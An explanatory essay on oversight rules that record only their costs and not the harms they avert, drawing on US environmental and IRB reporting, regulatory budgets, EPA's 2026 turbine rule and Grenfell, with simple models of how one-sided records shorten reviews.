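# Oversight rules that report only their costs, and the incentives this creates

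## What does it mean for an oversight rule to report only its costs?

Governments, hospitals, universities and companies often require someone to check an action for possible harm before it goes ahead. For example, a federal agency studies how a new road will affect a marsh before construction starts, and an ethics board reviews the plan of a medical study before any patient joins. These checks take time and money, and many institutions track both carefully, but far fewer track the harm that the checks prevent.

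United States environmental law contains a plain case. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they carry out, fund or permit. In 2023 Congress amended the act to set deadlines of one year for a shorter study, called an environmental assessment, and two years for a full environmental impact statement. The amendment also requires the head of each agency to send Congress a yearly list of the reviews that ran late. Each entry must give the reason for the delay, the office responsible, the start date and the expected completion date. The Council on Environmental Quality (2025), a White House office, collected the agencies' answers for the two years to June 2025 and counted 153 late assessments and 2 late impact statements.

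One of the 153 concerned Beale Air Force Base in California, where the Air Force planned to rebuild two entrance gates. Under "Explanation for missed deadline", it reported finding unmapped wetlands on the site. Another concerned a training route for military aircraft at Altus Air Force Base in Oklahoma. The Air Force needed more time to study extra airspace so that the route would avoid the site of the Sand Creek Massacre, where US troops killed Cheyenne and Arapaho people in 1864. Many other entries in the Council on Environmental Quality's list give only the applicant or a heavy workload as the reason for the delay, and the Beale entry also cites a loss of staff. But the reviewers at Beale and Altus may well have prevented some damage, and the only place to report that was in the explanation for a missed deadline.

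An *oversight procedure* is a check that can delay, change or stop an action because the action might cause harm. *Cost-only reporting* is a duty or practice of recording what such a procedure costs in time, money or wrong refusals, without also recording the harm it prevents. *Averted harm* is harm that the procedure prevented and that would otherwise have happened. If the builders at Beale would have noticed the wetlands and moved the gates without the review, the review averted no harm there.

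Reporting only a rule's costs need not involve bad faith. Someone waiting for a permit has a fair interest in knowing which office is delaying it. The problem arises when people use the list of late reviews to judge whether the reviews are worth having.

### Four outcomes and the traces they leave

A yes-or-no check has four possible outcomes, because reviewers can stop or pass an action and the action can be harmful or safe. Two of these outcomes are mistakes. A *missed harm* is a harmful action that the procedure let through, and a *false stop* is a safe action that it blocked or delayed beyond the ordinary wait. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting's theoretical model of how regulators approve products, uses the statistical terms for these mistakes: approving a bad product is a Type I error and rejecting a good one is a Type II error.

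Suppose a board reviews 1,000 proposals, 20 of which would cause harm if they went ahead. The board stops 15 of the harmful proposals and 30 safe ones. It passes the other 5 harmful proposals and 950 safe ones. Proposers wait 10 days for each answer.

| Outcome | Proposals | What the files hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action stopped | 15 | A refusal and the board's reasons, with nothing to confirm that harm would have followed |
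| Safe action stopped (false stop) | 30 | A refusal and the board's reasons, perhaps with a complaint from the applicant |
| Harmful action passed (missed harm) | 5 | An approval, then an injury or an investigation |
| Safe action passed | 950 | An approval and the dates of a 10-day wait |

At the end of the year, the board's record shows 45 stops, 10,000 proposal-days of delay and 5 failures. It doesn't show that 15 of the stops averted harm, and no one can tell which 15 by reading the refusals, because the board thought it had good reasons for all 45.

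Real files have the same defect. One entry on the list of late reviews concerns dredging at a boatyard in Pinellas County, Florida. The Army Corps of Engineers refused the permit in January 2025, after a "non-concurrence" and further talks with the US Fish and Wildlife Service. The entry records a missed deadline whether the refusal protected wildlife or blocked a harmless job.

A second board might also review 1,000 proposals, of which only 5 are harmful. It misses all 5, stops 45 safe proposals and passes the other 950, again taking 10 days over each proposal. Its record shows 45 stops, 10,000 proposal-days of delay and 5 failures, the same figures as the first board's. Closing this second board would lose nothing, whereas closing the first would let 15 more harmful projects go ahead. Someone who has only the two records can't tell which board to close.

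The useful board uses about 667 proposal-days and makes two false stops for each harm it averts. That is probably worthwhile if the typical harm is a death, but clearly not if it is a badly worded questionnaire. Readers can't begin to make this judgment from the record, because it reports the days and false stops but omits the number of harms averted.

The grid of four also leaves out an important case, since reviewers often ask for changes to a proposal instead of blocking it or approving it as submitted. At Altus, they would probably approve a flight route after it was moved. A yes-or-no tally would count this as an approval, so some averted harm is also among the approvals, where few people would look for it.

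The record of costs is also incomplete. Ten thousand proposal-days measures how long proposals waited, not how much the waiting hurt people. A ten-day delay may hurt no one if it holds up a survey of sleeping habits, but it could matter a great deal to a patient who is running out of time if it holds up a trial of a promising cancer drug. Chaudhuri and Lo, writing about drug approval, include among the regulator's errors the failure to approve a safe and effective therapy that could have eased the burden of disease. A count of days leaves out the patients such a therapy would have helped. It can also overstate the damage. The Air Force noted that the delay at Beale would not affect its mission because the gates had no funding yet, but the review was still listed as one of 153.

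A record that reports only costs is a poor guide even to cost, because the harm done by waiting is often as hard to see as the harm averted by checking. Some critics of drug regulation base their case on this. Henry Miller of the Hoover Institution, whose argument appears in NCPA's *FDA Interest vs Public Interest*, calls wrongful refusals "usually nonevents" and expects regulators to be too cautious as a result.

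### Three sources of the imbalance

Sometimes a rule creates the imbalance. The 2023 amendment to NEPA requires agencies to report late reviews, but not what reviews changed. Impact statements discuss the likely effects of a project and its alternatives, so a patient reader could sometimes work out what a particular review achieved, but no one is required to compile these results. In December 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require more figures of the same kind. Under the *Studying NEPA's Impact on Projects Act* (Bill Sponsor, 2025), agencies would report each year on the page length, cost and preparation time of their impact statements and the lawsuits they drew, but not on the damage avoided. The outcomes of those lawsuits would provide some evidence of quality, since a judge who sets a decision aside has usually found a fault in it.

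Habit can produce the same gap without any rule. Federal regulations do not require institutional review boards, the US ethics boards that review research on human subjects, to measure their own quality, so the boards choose what to measure. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that 9 of the 11 boards questioned collected performance data. Most of the measures concerned the volume of reviews, turnaround time, customer satisfaction or compliance with regulations. Three boards tracked unexpected risks to subjects, misconduct by investigators or complaints from participants. Officials at one board pointed out that even these measures are indirect, because the board's review may not have affected whether such events occurred.

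GAO does not generalise from its small sample of eleven boards, but the figures that two large institutions publish fit the pattern. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) gives a median of 22 days for the nine proposals that went to the full board in the third quarter of 2026. The university also asks researchers after each decision whether the board focused properly on protecting the rights and safety of subjects, and 88 percent of the answers were "strongly agree". This is the closest the page comes to measuring protection, and the answers come from researchers whose plans the board had just reviewed.

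The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *IRB Annual Dashboard 2025* (2025) reports that new studies needing full-board review took 93 days on average, up from 85 the year before. About half of that time passed outside the board's office, with sponsors, study teams and others. The school marks a rise of more than two days in red and a fall of more than two days in green. The quicker review process for lower-risk studies was marked green because its average fell from 81 days to 64. The office may have cut idle time, or its staff may have begun to read less closely, but the dashboard has no data that would distinguish the two.

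Reporting only costs easily becomes a habit because delays are easier to count than protected patients. Submission software dates every file, but to count the patients a rule protected, someone would first have to decide what would have happened to them without it.

That difficulty would create an imbalance even if every rule and habit changed, because an averted harm is an event that did not occur. Fineberg (2013), in *The Paradox of Disease Prevention*, lists the invisibility of success among the reasons people resist prevention in practice while praising it in principle. Epidemiology Monitor (2014) reported a shorter version from a lecture: "We count what occurs, not what does not." Fineberg adds that the benefits of prevention often go to someone other than the person who pays. The same is usually true of an oversight procedure, where the applicant knows about the wait but the stranger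 who escapes injury will probably never hear that there was a danger.

Safety researchers have argued about the same problem for decades. *HRO and RE* (Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues, 2019), a comparison of two schools of safety research, revisits Karl Weick's description of safety as a "dynamic non-event". People constantly make adjustments to keep a dangerous system under control, and when they succeed there is nothing to observe. Erik Hollnagel found the phrase clever but asked how anyone could count, or even notice, a non-event. He proposed treating the things that go right as the events instead, since anyone who makes the effort can count those.

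This is good advice for studying how people work, but it does not supply the missing figure. In the example of the useful board, 995 of the 1,000 proposals ended without harm, and the board could count them. But 980 of those would have ended without harm even if the board had never met, so the board's contribution was the other 15. No one can observe what would have happened without the board, so the 980 can only be estimated, for instance by giving a board mock proposals with known flaws.

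The remedy depends on which source is at work. Congress can amend a reporting rule, and the head of an ethics board can decide to collect something besides dates. But neither can turn an averted harm into an entry that a clerk copies from a file. A rule that required a bare count of harms prevented would encourage reviewers to make up a number, perhaps by claiming all 45 stops as successes.

### Erosion and justified simplification

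*Erosion* is the gradual shortening, waiving or hollowing out of a procedure without evidence that it is no longer needed. The definition includes the condition about evidence because many checks are unnecessary and should be removed. If a board has two people read every proposal, and an audit of several years' files finds that the second reader never changed a decision or caught a flaw, dropping the second reader is justified simplification. The same change would be erosion if the board made it because last quarter's delay figure looked bad.

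Erosion is therefore a fault in how people decide, and it does not always end in harm. The procedure that erodes may have been useless all along. In that case, the people who let it go were lucky, because they had no grounds for thinking it was useless.

The Office for Human Research Protections, part of the US health department, completed 15 inspections of ethics boards in the 2010 fiscal year and none in 2021. Officials told GAO that inspections declined partly because the office preferred to settle complaints in other ways, such as contacting the institution directly. That could be a sensible change, but the office had never assessed how many inspections it needed, so it had no basis for concluding that zero was enough. The decline fits the definition of erosion, though nobody has shown that it harmed any research subjects.

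The Food and Drug Administration, which also inspects these boards, took a different course after the audit. According to GAO's later notes, the agency found that independent boards, those outside the institutions that run or sponsor research, reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it had picked for inspection. It also calculated that inspecting every board once in five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times as many as it was doing. The agency decided to inspect each independent board at least once every five years and to set no fixed timetable for the rest.

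This is much closer to justified simplification, because the agency looked at data first and put its effort where the research was. But the case is still incomplete, because the agency's figures measure how much research each kind of board handles, not whether an inspection makes anyone safer. GAO found that neither agency had assessed how well ethics boards protect people, partly because no one has validated a way to measure it.

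Cost-only reporting makes the two kinds of change hard to tell apart from outside. A manager who wants to drop or keep a check needs evidence of how much harm it prevents, and the reports don't include this. In the example, closing the useless board would be a justified simplification if someone had shown that it caught nothing. Its annual record could not show this, because the board that caught 15 harmful proposals filed an identical record.

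## Do such rules exist in law?

Several such rules exist, though most operate alongside another rule that covers benefits. The list of late environmental reviews comes from the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023. For each late review, the act requires "an explanation for any failure to meet such deadline". It also caps most impact statements at 150 pages and lets the sponsor of a delayed project ask a court to set a timetable.

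People who think a review was too shallow can also sue, under older law, but they have to find the fault themselves because Congress gets no yearly list of shallow reviews. The reporting duty has no end date. Congress collects similar deadline figures from the Food and Drug Administration.

### How a regulatory budget works

A *regulatory budget* restricts what an agency can do, unlike a list of late reviews, which can only embarrass it. The budget limits the total cost that the agency's new rules may impose on the public in a year, much as an ordinary budget limits what the agency may spend from taxes. The idea dates back to at least 1980, when Christopher DeMuth published an article on it, which Campau (2023) cites.

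President Trump has set up two such budgets. In the first, Executive Order 13771, *Reducing Regulation and Controlling Regulatory Costs* (2017), he asked that "at least two prior regulations be identified for elimination" for every new one, and capped the total first-year cost of new rules at zero, after subtracting savings from repeals. President Biden revoked it in January 2021. The second, Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), raised the number of repeals to ten and required a first-year total "significantly less than zero". It is now in use.

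Before issuing a rule, an agency works out whether it counts under the 2025 order. *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025) limits the count to "significant" rules and guidance that cost more than nothing. A rule is significant if, for example, it affects the economy by $100 million a year or raises a new legal question. Rules on defence, foreign affairs and immigration are exempt. The 2017 order also exempted the independent regulatory agencies (Mancini, 2017, *Guidance Implementing Executive Order 13771*), but the 2025 order covers them, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

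Next, the agency estimates what the rule will cost. To make rules comparable, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews regulations, tells agencies to treat every cost and saving as permanent unless they can show otherwise, and to discount future amounts at 7 percent a year. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* gives the example of a rule that costs $200 million every year, which has a present value of about $2.9 billion. An agency that saves $200 million once by delaying another requirement for a year gets credit for only $14 million a year. This is sound accounting because it stops agencies from offsetting a permanent cost with a one-time saving.

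The agency then looks for ten offsets whose savings together cover the cost. An offset can be much smaller than the new rule, such as withdrawing a guidance document or shortening a form, as long as it saves something. Agencies can save surplus offsets for later years and, with permission, use another agency's. Since fiscal year 2026, the budget director has also been able to give each agency a yearly cost allowance, which it may exceed only if the law requires the rule or the director approves it in writing.

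OIRA deliberately counts small repeals but only large new rules, to encourage agencies to clear away minor burdens. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank that favours deregulation, the White House reported 129 rules out for each one in during fiscal year 2025, with savings of $212 billion. Because of how OIRA counts, this ratio doesn't mean that agencies repealed 129 rules as large as each new one. American Action Forum's *2025 The Year in Regulation* put the net savings from that year's final rules at nearly $130 billion, and attributed much of the total to two rulemakings. The two savings figures cover different twelve-month periods, so they needn't match.

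Benefits do not enter the budget. When an effect could be called either a benefit or a negative cost, Clark tells agencies to follow their past practice. Clark's example is the medical bills that people avoid because of a safety rule. If an agency has always counted these avoided bills as a benefit, they stay out of the budget. The same convention applies to repeals. An agency that repealed a rule requiring guards on a cutting machine would record the price of the guards as a saving and subtract nothing for the extra hospital bills.

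A separate order, Executive Order 12866 from 1993, still requires agencies to weigh the benefits and costs of each rule and to issue it only if the benefits justify the costs. Clark's guidance repeats this requirement and applies it to repeals too. A new rule therefore has to pass this test and then fit within the agency's budget, which counts only costs.

The guidance gives an example in which an agency issues a rule costing $150 million and offsets it with ten repeals that save $200 million. The table adds invented benefits for two cases. The new rule prevents $600 million of harm in both, but the ten old rules had been preventing $900 million of harm in the first case and $40 million in the second.

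| | Budget entry | Net effect if the old rules were valuable | Net effect if the old rules did little |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule | $150 million cost | $450 million gain | $450 million gain |
| Ten repeals | $200 million saving | $700 million loss | $160 million gain |
| Total | $50 million saving | $250 million loss | $610 million gain |

The budget entry is the same in both cases. The 1993 order ought to prevent the first case, because an agency that weighed the benefits would see that it shouldn't repeal those ten rules. But this protection works only if someone estimates the benefits and takes the estimate seriously. OIRA's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* also makes repeals easier by letting agencies do less to comply with several other executive orders when they remove rules, on the ground that those orders were written with new regulation in mind.

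Opponents of the 2017 order challenged it in court, arguing in a complaint published by Earthjustice that it made agencies disregard benefits "even when the benefits far exceed costs". The case ended in 2019 without a ruling on that argument because the judge found that the plaintiffs had not shown that the order injured them.

### Why anyone would want to count only costs

The defenders of these budgets know that rules have benefits, but they distrust the estimates because an agency that wants to issue a rule also writes the analysis of what it will achieve, and so has a reason to overstate the benefits. Williams, in a response for the Mercatus Center to one of the budget office's reports to Congress, argued that agencies had been doing this, partly by presenting costs to consumers as benefits. Crews (2010), in *The Regulatory Right to Know Act*, went further and recommended that agencies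 "emphasize costs rather than benefits" and that the budget office be more willing to criticise any benefits they did claim.

Another argument for a cap, which the 2017 order relies on, compares it to an ordinary budget. Congress limits what an agency spends from taxes, but not the billions it can make private firms spend. A cap also gives the agency a reason to review its old rules and find the useless ones, work that otherwise wins officials little credit.

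This last point seems right, and it is the best thing about a regulatory budget. In the second case in the table, the agency did what the defenders hope for. The worry about inflated benefits is reasonable, but it doesn't justify leaving benefits out. Agencies also write the cost estimates, and a cap gives them a motive to understate the cost of a new rule and exaggerate the savings from a repeal. To guard against this, Clark's White House guidance says that an agency repealing a recent rule should generally not claim savings greater than the costs it originally predicted, unless it has good new evidence. Reviewers could be equally skeptical of benefit estimates.

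The Center for Progressive Reform, which opposes the 2025 order, makes a more basic objection. A spending budget makes sense because money is limited, but the amount of worthwhile regulation has no natural maximum, since new industries create new hazards. If every rule must already be worth more than it costs, a cap that blocks one makes the public worse off. Defenders of the cap can reply that many rules pass this test only on paper, which returns the dispute to whether the benefit estimates can be trusted.

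### The law that requires both

Congress has asked for these estimates for decades. The Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, passed in 2000 as part of a spending law, requires the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to report every year on federal rules. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness reproduces the wording from the previous year's version, which calls for "an estimate of the total annual costs and benefits", including effects that no one can quantify. OMB's *Draft 2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits* (2005) gave totals for both and reviewed ten years of major rules.

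Federal law already contains a model of a *two-sided report*, one that sets an estimate of averted harm beside the costs. But a weakness of the Right-to-Know Act is that the totals are predictions, because the budget office mostly adds up estimates that agencies made before their rules took effect. The totals also depend heavily on air pollution rules. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a critique from a research institute in environmental economics, notes that reductions in deaths from ozone and fine particles accounted for most of the benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades. If the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stops putting a value on preventing those deaths, the totals will lose their largest benefit.

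### EPA stops valuing cleaner air in dollars

EPA did stop in January 2026, in a rule about gas turbines. The turbines burn gas to generate electricity or drive pumps, and they emit nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles in the air. The fine particles are called PM2.5 because they are less than 2.5 micrometres across. Both ozone and fine particles can damage the lungs, and researchers have linked fine particles to early death.

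The agency had proposed a stricter version of the rule at the end of 2024, which it expected to cut emissions by 198 tons in 2027, rising to 2,659 tons in 2032. To value the cuts, EPA (2024) multiplied the tons by an average health benefit per ton. At the lower first-year value for fine particles, $15,400 a ton, 198 tons come to about $3 million, or $3.6 million after adjusting for inflation. After adding ozone and the later years, and discounting, the total was between $200 million and $670 million, nearly all of it from avoided deaths. After subtracting costs and some harmful side effects, EPA announced net benefits of up to $340 million.

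The agency acknowledged that these figures were rough. It had no time to model how the pollution would travel, and it didn't know where the unbuilt turbines would stand. It also had no per-ton value for turbines, so it used the one for industrial boilers. When it tried the values for power plants and gas pipelines instead, the results ranged from 23 percent lower to 11 percent higher.

The final rule, EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), is much looser, and a lawyer quoted in Clean Air Task Force's *EPA's final rule falls short of proposed limits on air pollution* (2026) calls it "far weaker than what was proposed in 2024." Only large turbines that run more than 45 percent of the time have to meet a limit based on the best equipment for removing nitrogen oxides, and nearly all new turbines of that kind already have that equipment. Large,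 efficient turbines that run less often may now emit 25 parts per million, up from 15.

The accompanying study, EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), estimates that the stricter limits will cost $19.4 million through 2032, using a 3 percent discount rate. It estimates that the looser limit will save $53 million to $106 million, mostly because efficient turbines burn less fuel. The rule therefore appears to produce a net saving of $34 million to $87 million.

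The study gives the effect on pollution only in tons. Its yearly figures add up to anything from a cut of 765 tons to an increase of 220 tons over the six years, depending on how many efficient turbines companies build. The 2024 proposal's figures add up to a cut of about 8,800 tons. The agency puts no dollar value on the difference and writes that "the EPA is no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". It will keep counting emissions and may return to dollar values once it is confident in the modelling.

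EPA gives uncertainty as its reason. It argues that its earlier estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision", and that using an average value per ton makes this worse because a ton of pollution does more harm upwind of a city than in a desert. It also doubts the estimates for places where the air already meets national standards, and is considering whether to treat health effects below those standards separately.

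The first complaint has some force for this rule, since the 2024 figures applied borrowed values to machines whose locations were unknown. But the usual response to uncertainty is to give a wide range. Even with the least favourable of the three per-ton values, the low estimate for the 2024 proposal would have been about $150 million. Someone who doubts the link between small amounts of pollution and early death could argue for an even lower figure, and EPA could have published that figure with its reasons. Without a figure, a reader comparing dollar amounts will probably treat the benefit as zero.

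Resources for the Future makes this case at length. EPA has published ranges and confidence intervals for decades, and outside scientific panels have repeatedly reviewed and supported its methods. The national standards also don't mark a level below which the air is harmless. When the agency tightened its fine-particle standard in 2024, it cited continuing evidence that the risk of death rises linearly with exposure, with no safe threshold, although it acknowledged more uncertainty at low concentrations.

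The critics also ask why uncertainty should count only against benefits. The turbine study covers uncertainty about costs in one short section. It gives a range for savings, based on different guesses about how many efficient turbines companies will build, but a single figure at each discount rate for the cost of complying with the stricter limits. For some small turbines, the agency had no data on the equipment it expected companies to use, so it used the price of a different, more expensive kind and noted that the resulting cost estimate was probably too high.

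The study also credits each efficient turbine with thirty years of fuel savings but counts the running costs of the stricter limits only through 2032, which makes the rule look cheaper than a consistent comparison would. Its dollar total includes the fuel savings but leaves out the same turbines' higher nitrogen oxide emissions, which are measured in tons.

The missing figure did not matter very much for the rule as it stands. At the low 2024 value for fine particles, the net cut in 2032 would be worth between $250,000 and $5 million. But without the figure, readers lost the comparison with the stricter proposal, whose estimated health benefits ran to hundreds of millions of dollars. The practice could matter far more for larger rules. EPA had estimated that its 2024 standard for fine particles would produce up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032 and prevent up to 4,500 early deaths.

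The law limits the effect of the change on national air standards like that one. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act does not allow EPA to consider cost when it sets them. The agency has to set a level that protects public health with an adequate margin of safety. The turbine rule falls under a different part of the act, which requires EPA to consider cost. The regulatory budget still indirectly affects the national standards, because Clark's guidance generally calls for an agency to offset the cost of such a rule by cutting other rules.

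The turbine rule took effect on 16 March 2026, and EPA has since corrected technical and typographical errors in it. The Environmental Defense Fund has published an objection that calls parts of the rule arbitrary and capricious, the legal term for a decision without adequate reasons. EPA has continued to model air pollution in later rules. In February 2026 it repealed some limits on toxic emissions from power plants, and the study for that repeal, EPA (2026), has sections on ozone and fine-particle modelling and on human health. However, the turbine study also discussed health effects but left them out of the dollar totals.

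### The Business Impact Target and Grenfell Tower

Britain put a version of this accounting into law. The Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 required the government to set a Business Impact Target for the "economic impact on business activities" of its regulations, and to report on it every year. The first target was a saving of £10 billion over five years.

Officials scored each measure by its equivalent annual net direct cost to business. They took the direct costs to firms, subtracted the direct benefits to firms, and spread the result evenly over the years. For a permanent measure, they then multiplied the yearly figure by five. Suppose a rule on safer building materials cost builders £20 million a year and saved them nothing. It would add £100 million to the score, however many lives it saved, because the score left out benefits to tenants. Departments still had to estimate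 the wider effects on society in a separate part of their analysis, which ministers could consult, but those effects didn't count towards the target.

Parliament abolished the target in 2023 through the Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act. In March 2025 the Labour government returned to the idea, promising to cut the administrative cost of regulation to business by a quarter before the next election.

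The target grew out of earlier rules of the same kind. From 2011, a department that wanted to impose a new cost on business had to remove an equal one, and from 2013 it had to remove twice as much. These rules were in force in the years before the Grenfell Tower fire of June 2017, which spread through combustible cladding on the outside walls of a west London block of flats and killed 72 people.

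The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report (2024) found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding and insulation. It also blamed the architects and builders, the landlord, the bodies that certified the products, and the government department responsible for building regulations. The department had known about the danger for years. In a test it commissioned in 2001, panels of the type later used on the tower burned violently, but it neither published the result nor tightened its guidance. After an earlier fire killed six people at Lakanal House in south London, a coroner asked the department in 2013 to review its fire-safety guidance, but officials showed no urgency.

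The inquiry linked this last delay to deregulation. It found that in the years after Lakanal House, the government's drive to cut regulation so dominated the department's thinking that "matters affecting the safety of life were ignored, delayed or disregarded". Eric Pickles, the minister in charge from 2010 to 2015, told the inquiry that the drive had not covered the building regulations. The inquiry rejected this because his own officials and documents from the time contradicted him.

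This is strong evidence that pressure to reduce costs to business can weaken a safety rule or stop officials from improving one, but weaker evidence about the accounting itself. The inquiry blamed a political programme that included ministers' speeches and a public campaign against red tape as well as the one-in, one-out rule. It did not find that the Business Impact Target caused the fire, and the dates make that unlikely, because work on the tower's refurbishment had begun before the target became law. Officials who expected to need an offset for any tighter guidance had a reason to delay it. But the department also failed to act in 2001, when the test panels burned and it had no offset rule.

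## How does a one-sided record change what a reviewer does?

The Grenfell case can't separate the effect of the accounting from the effect of the politics around it. A model can isolate the incentive by leaving out almost everything else, but its conclusions are only as reliable as its assumptions.

### How long should a review take?

Suppose a reviewer has to check a plan before it goes ahead. *Review depth* is how much time and effort the reviewer spends before deciding, measured here in days, t. Each day costs c in delay and staff time. Without review, the plan would cause expected harm H, the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. The reviewer finds the obvious problems first and the obscure ones later, so each day removes the same fraction of the remaining harm. After t days, the remaining harm is H·e^(−kt), where k measures how quickly the reviewer finds problems.

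Society pays for both the delay and the remaining harm, so the total cost is

ct + H·e^(−kt)

A little more review adds to the first term at a rate of c per day and reduces the second at a rate of kH·e^(−kt) per day. The reviewer should continue while the saving is greater than the cost, and stop when the two are equal:

kH·e^(−kt) = c

e^(−kt) = c/(kH)

t* = (1/k)·ln(kH/c)

Let c be $1 million, H be $200 million and k be 0.1. Then kH/c is 20, the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, and the best depth is about 30 days. The first day of review removes about $19 million of expected harm. The 30th day removes slightly more than the $1 million it costs, and the 31st would remove slightly less than $1 million. Stopping at 30 days costs $30 million in delay and leaves $10 million of expected harm, for a total of $40 million.

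Now suppose that the reviewer answers for all of the delay but only a share v of the harm. Cost-only reporting tends to make v small, but rarely zero, since a disaster may still lead to an investigation. The reviewer now minimises ct + vH·e^(−kt), which is the same problem with vH in place of H, so the chosen depth is

t = (1/k)·ln(kvH/c) = t* + (1/k)·ln v

Because v is less than one, ln v is negative and the review is too short. If the formula gives a negative number, the reviewer skips the review.

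When v is 0.25, the reviewer stops after about 16 days. This saves $14 million in delay but leaves $40 million of harm, so the total rises to $56 million. When v is 0.05, the reviewer is held accountable for only about $0.95 million of the $19 million of harm that the first day would remove. That is less than the day costs, so the reviewer does no review and society bears the full $200 million.

A reviewer can also face the opposite imbalance, answering for all of the harm but only a quarter of the delay. Replacing c with c/4 in the formula gives about 44 days and a total of $46 million.

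| What the reviewer answers for | Days of review | Cost of delay | Harm left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the harm and all the delay | 30 | $30m | $10m | $40m |
| A quarter of the harm, all the delay | 16 | $16m | $40m | $56m |
| 5 percent of the harm or less, all the delay | 0 | $0 | $200m | $200m |
| All the harm, a quarter of the delay | 44 | $44m | $2.5m | $46m |

The fourfold imbalance costs society $16 million when it favours speed but $6 million when it favours caution, because the early days of a review remove far more harm than the late ones. In the model, every day of delay costs the same $1 million. If the daily cost instead rises as the wait gets longer, as it might for patients whose disease is advancing, the two extra weeks of review could easily do more damage than the two missing weeks.

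A reviewer who is held responsible for a quarter of the harm and a quarter of the delay chooses 30 days, the same as society would. The damage comes from holding the reviewer more responsible for delay than for harm, so a manager could in principle fix the problem by putting less weight on delay instead of finding a way to measure harm.

The lost time doesn't depend on how dangerous the plan is. With v at 0.25, the reviewer cuts about 14 days from the review whether the plan could cause $200 million of harm or $2 billion. Very dangerous plans therefore get shorter reviews, while mildly dangerous ones get no review. If H were only $20 million, the best depth would be about 7 days and this reviewer would spend none.

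### What could break the model?

In the model, the reviewer chooses how long to take. A binding deadline, like those US drug reviewers work towards, limits that choice, but a reviewer with a fixed number of days can still decide how carefully to read.

It also assumes that every day of work achieves something. Suppose instead that the only useful check is a laboratory test that takes 20 days and removes 90 percent of the $200 million harm. The test costs $20 million in delay and saves $180 million. A reviewer with v at 0.25 would still run the whole test, because a quarter of $180 million is $45 million, which is more than the test costs. In a case like this, a one-sided record changes nothing until it lowers v below about 0.11, at which point the reviewer drops the test entirely.

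The model also leaves out false stops, where a reviewer blocks a safe plan. If a longer review clears up doubts about safe plans, applicants gain from some of the delay and the best review is deeper than the formula suggests. If it mainly gives reviewers time to think of objections to safe plans, the best review is shallower. The model treats H as constant, but applicants who expect a shallow review have less reason to fix problems before they apply, which would make the plans more dangerous. It also describes a single decision, so it can't show whether v falls over many quiet years.

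The most important assumption for the policy debate is that the reviewer knows H. Suppose the reviewer believes that the plan threatens $800 million of harm when it really threatens $200 million. A reviewer who answered for the full $800 million would review for about 44 days. With v at 0.25, the reviewer answers for only a quarter of that, so the two errors cancel exactly and the review takes 30 days. This is the best case for defenders of regulatory budgets. But the errors cancel only by luck, and without an estimate of averted harm nobody can tell whether they have cancelled.

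### Measured and unmeasured work

Someone who can't change the length of a review can still choose between reading closely and clearing the queue. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how pay affects such choices. In their model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and giving more to one makes it harder to attend to the others. The worker willingly works up to some limit and needs extra pay only to go beyond it. The employer pays a fixed wage and can add a bonus that rises with measured performance.

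Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can tell whether the builder finished on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the builder ignores these. If the owner offers any bonus for punctuality, the builder puts all effort into finishing on time, because courtesy and detail earn nothing. On a fixed wage, the builder has no reason to favour either task and is willing to divide the time as the owner asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the fixed wage is better for this job, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. They use the result to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward timely completion, while commercial construction contracts, where buyers can specify and check quality, often do.

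An office that ranks its reviewers by turnaround time is offering a bonus for punctuality, even if the bonus consists only of praise. Whether this does damage depends on how the tasks interact. When the employer can't measure the second task at all but wants some of both, the best bonus for the measured task has the same sign as

B₁ − B₂·(C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. Suppose that close reading is worth three times as much as clearing files, and that C₁₂ is half of C₂₂. The expression is then 1 − 3 × 0.5, or −0.5, and the employer shouldn't reward speed at all. But if work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and a bonus for speed becomes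 more attractive. This might be true of an office where tidy files make it easier both to answer quickly and to spot problems.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend splitting jobs. If one employee does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest, the employer can reward the first strongly without distorting the work of the second. An ethics board could use dates to judge the person who collects missing documents, but not the person who reads the protocols. This could help at boards like Mount Sinai's, where much of the delay arises outside the board's office. It can't remove the conflict completely, because the time spent reading protocols is also part of the delay.

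*Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) applies a similar idea to government agencies. An agency decides whether to propose a rule and how much effort to put into it. The overseer, such as a court or the White House's regulatory office, sees only some of this effort and can only accept or reject the rule. For example, a court can check whether the agency compiled a long record and answered every comment, but is probably worse at judging the science. Both sides want a good rule, although they may disagree about how good it must be to justify changing the law.

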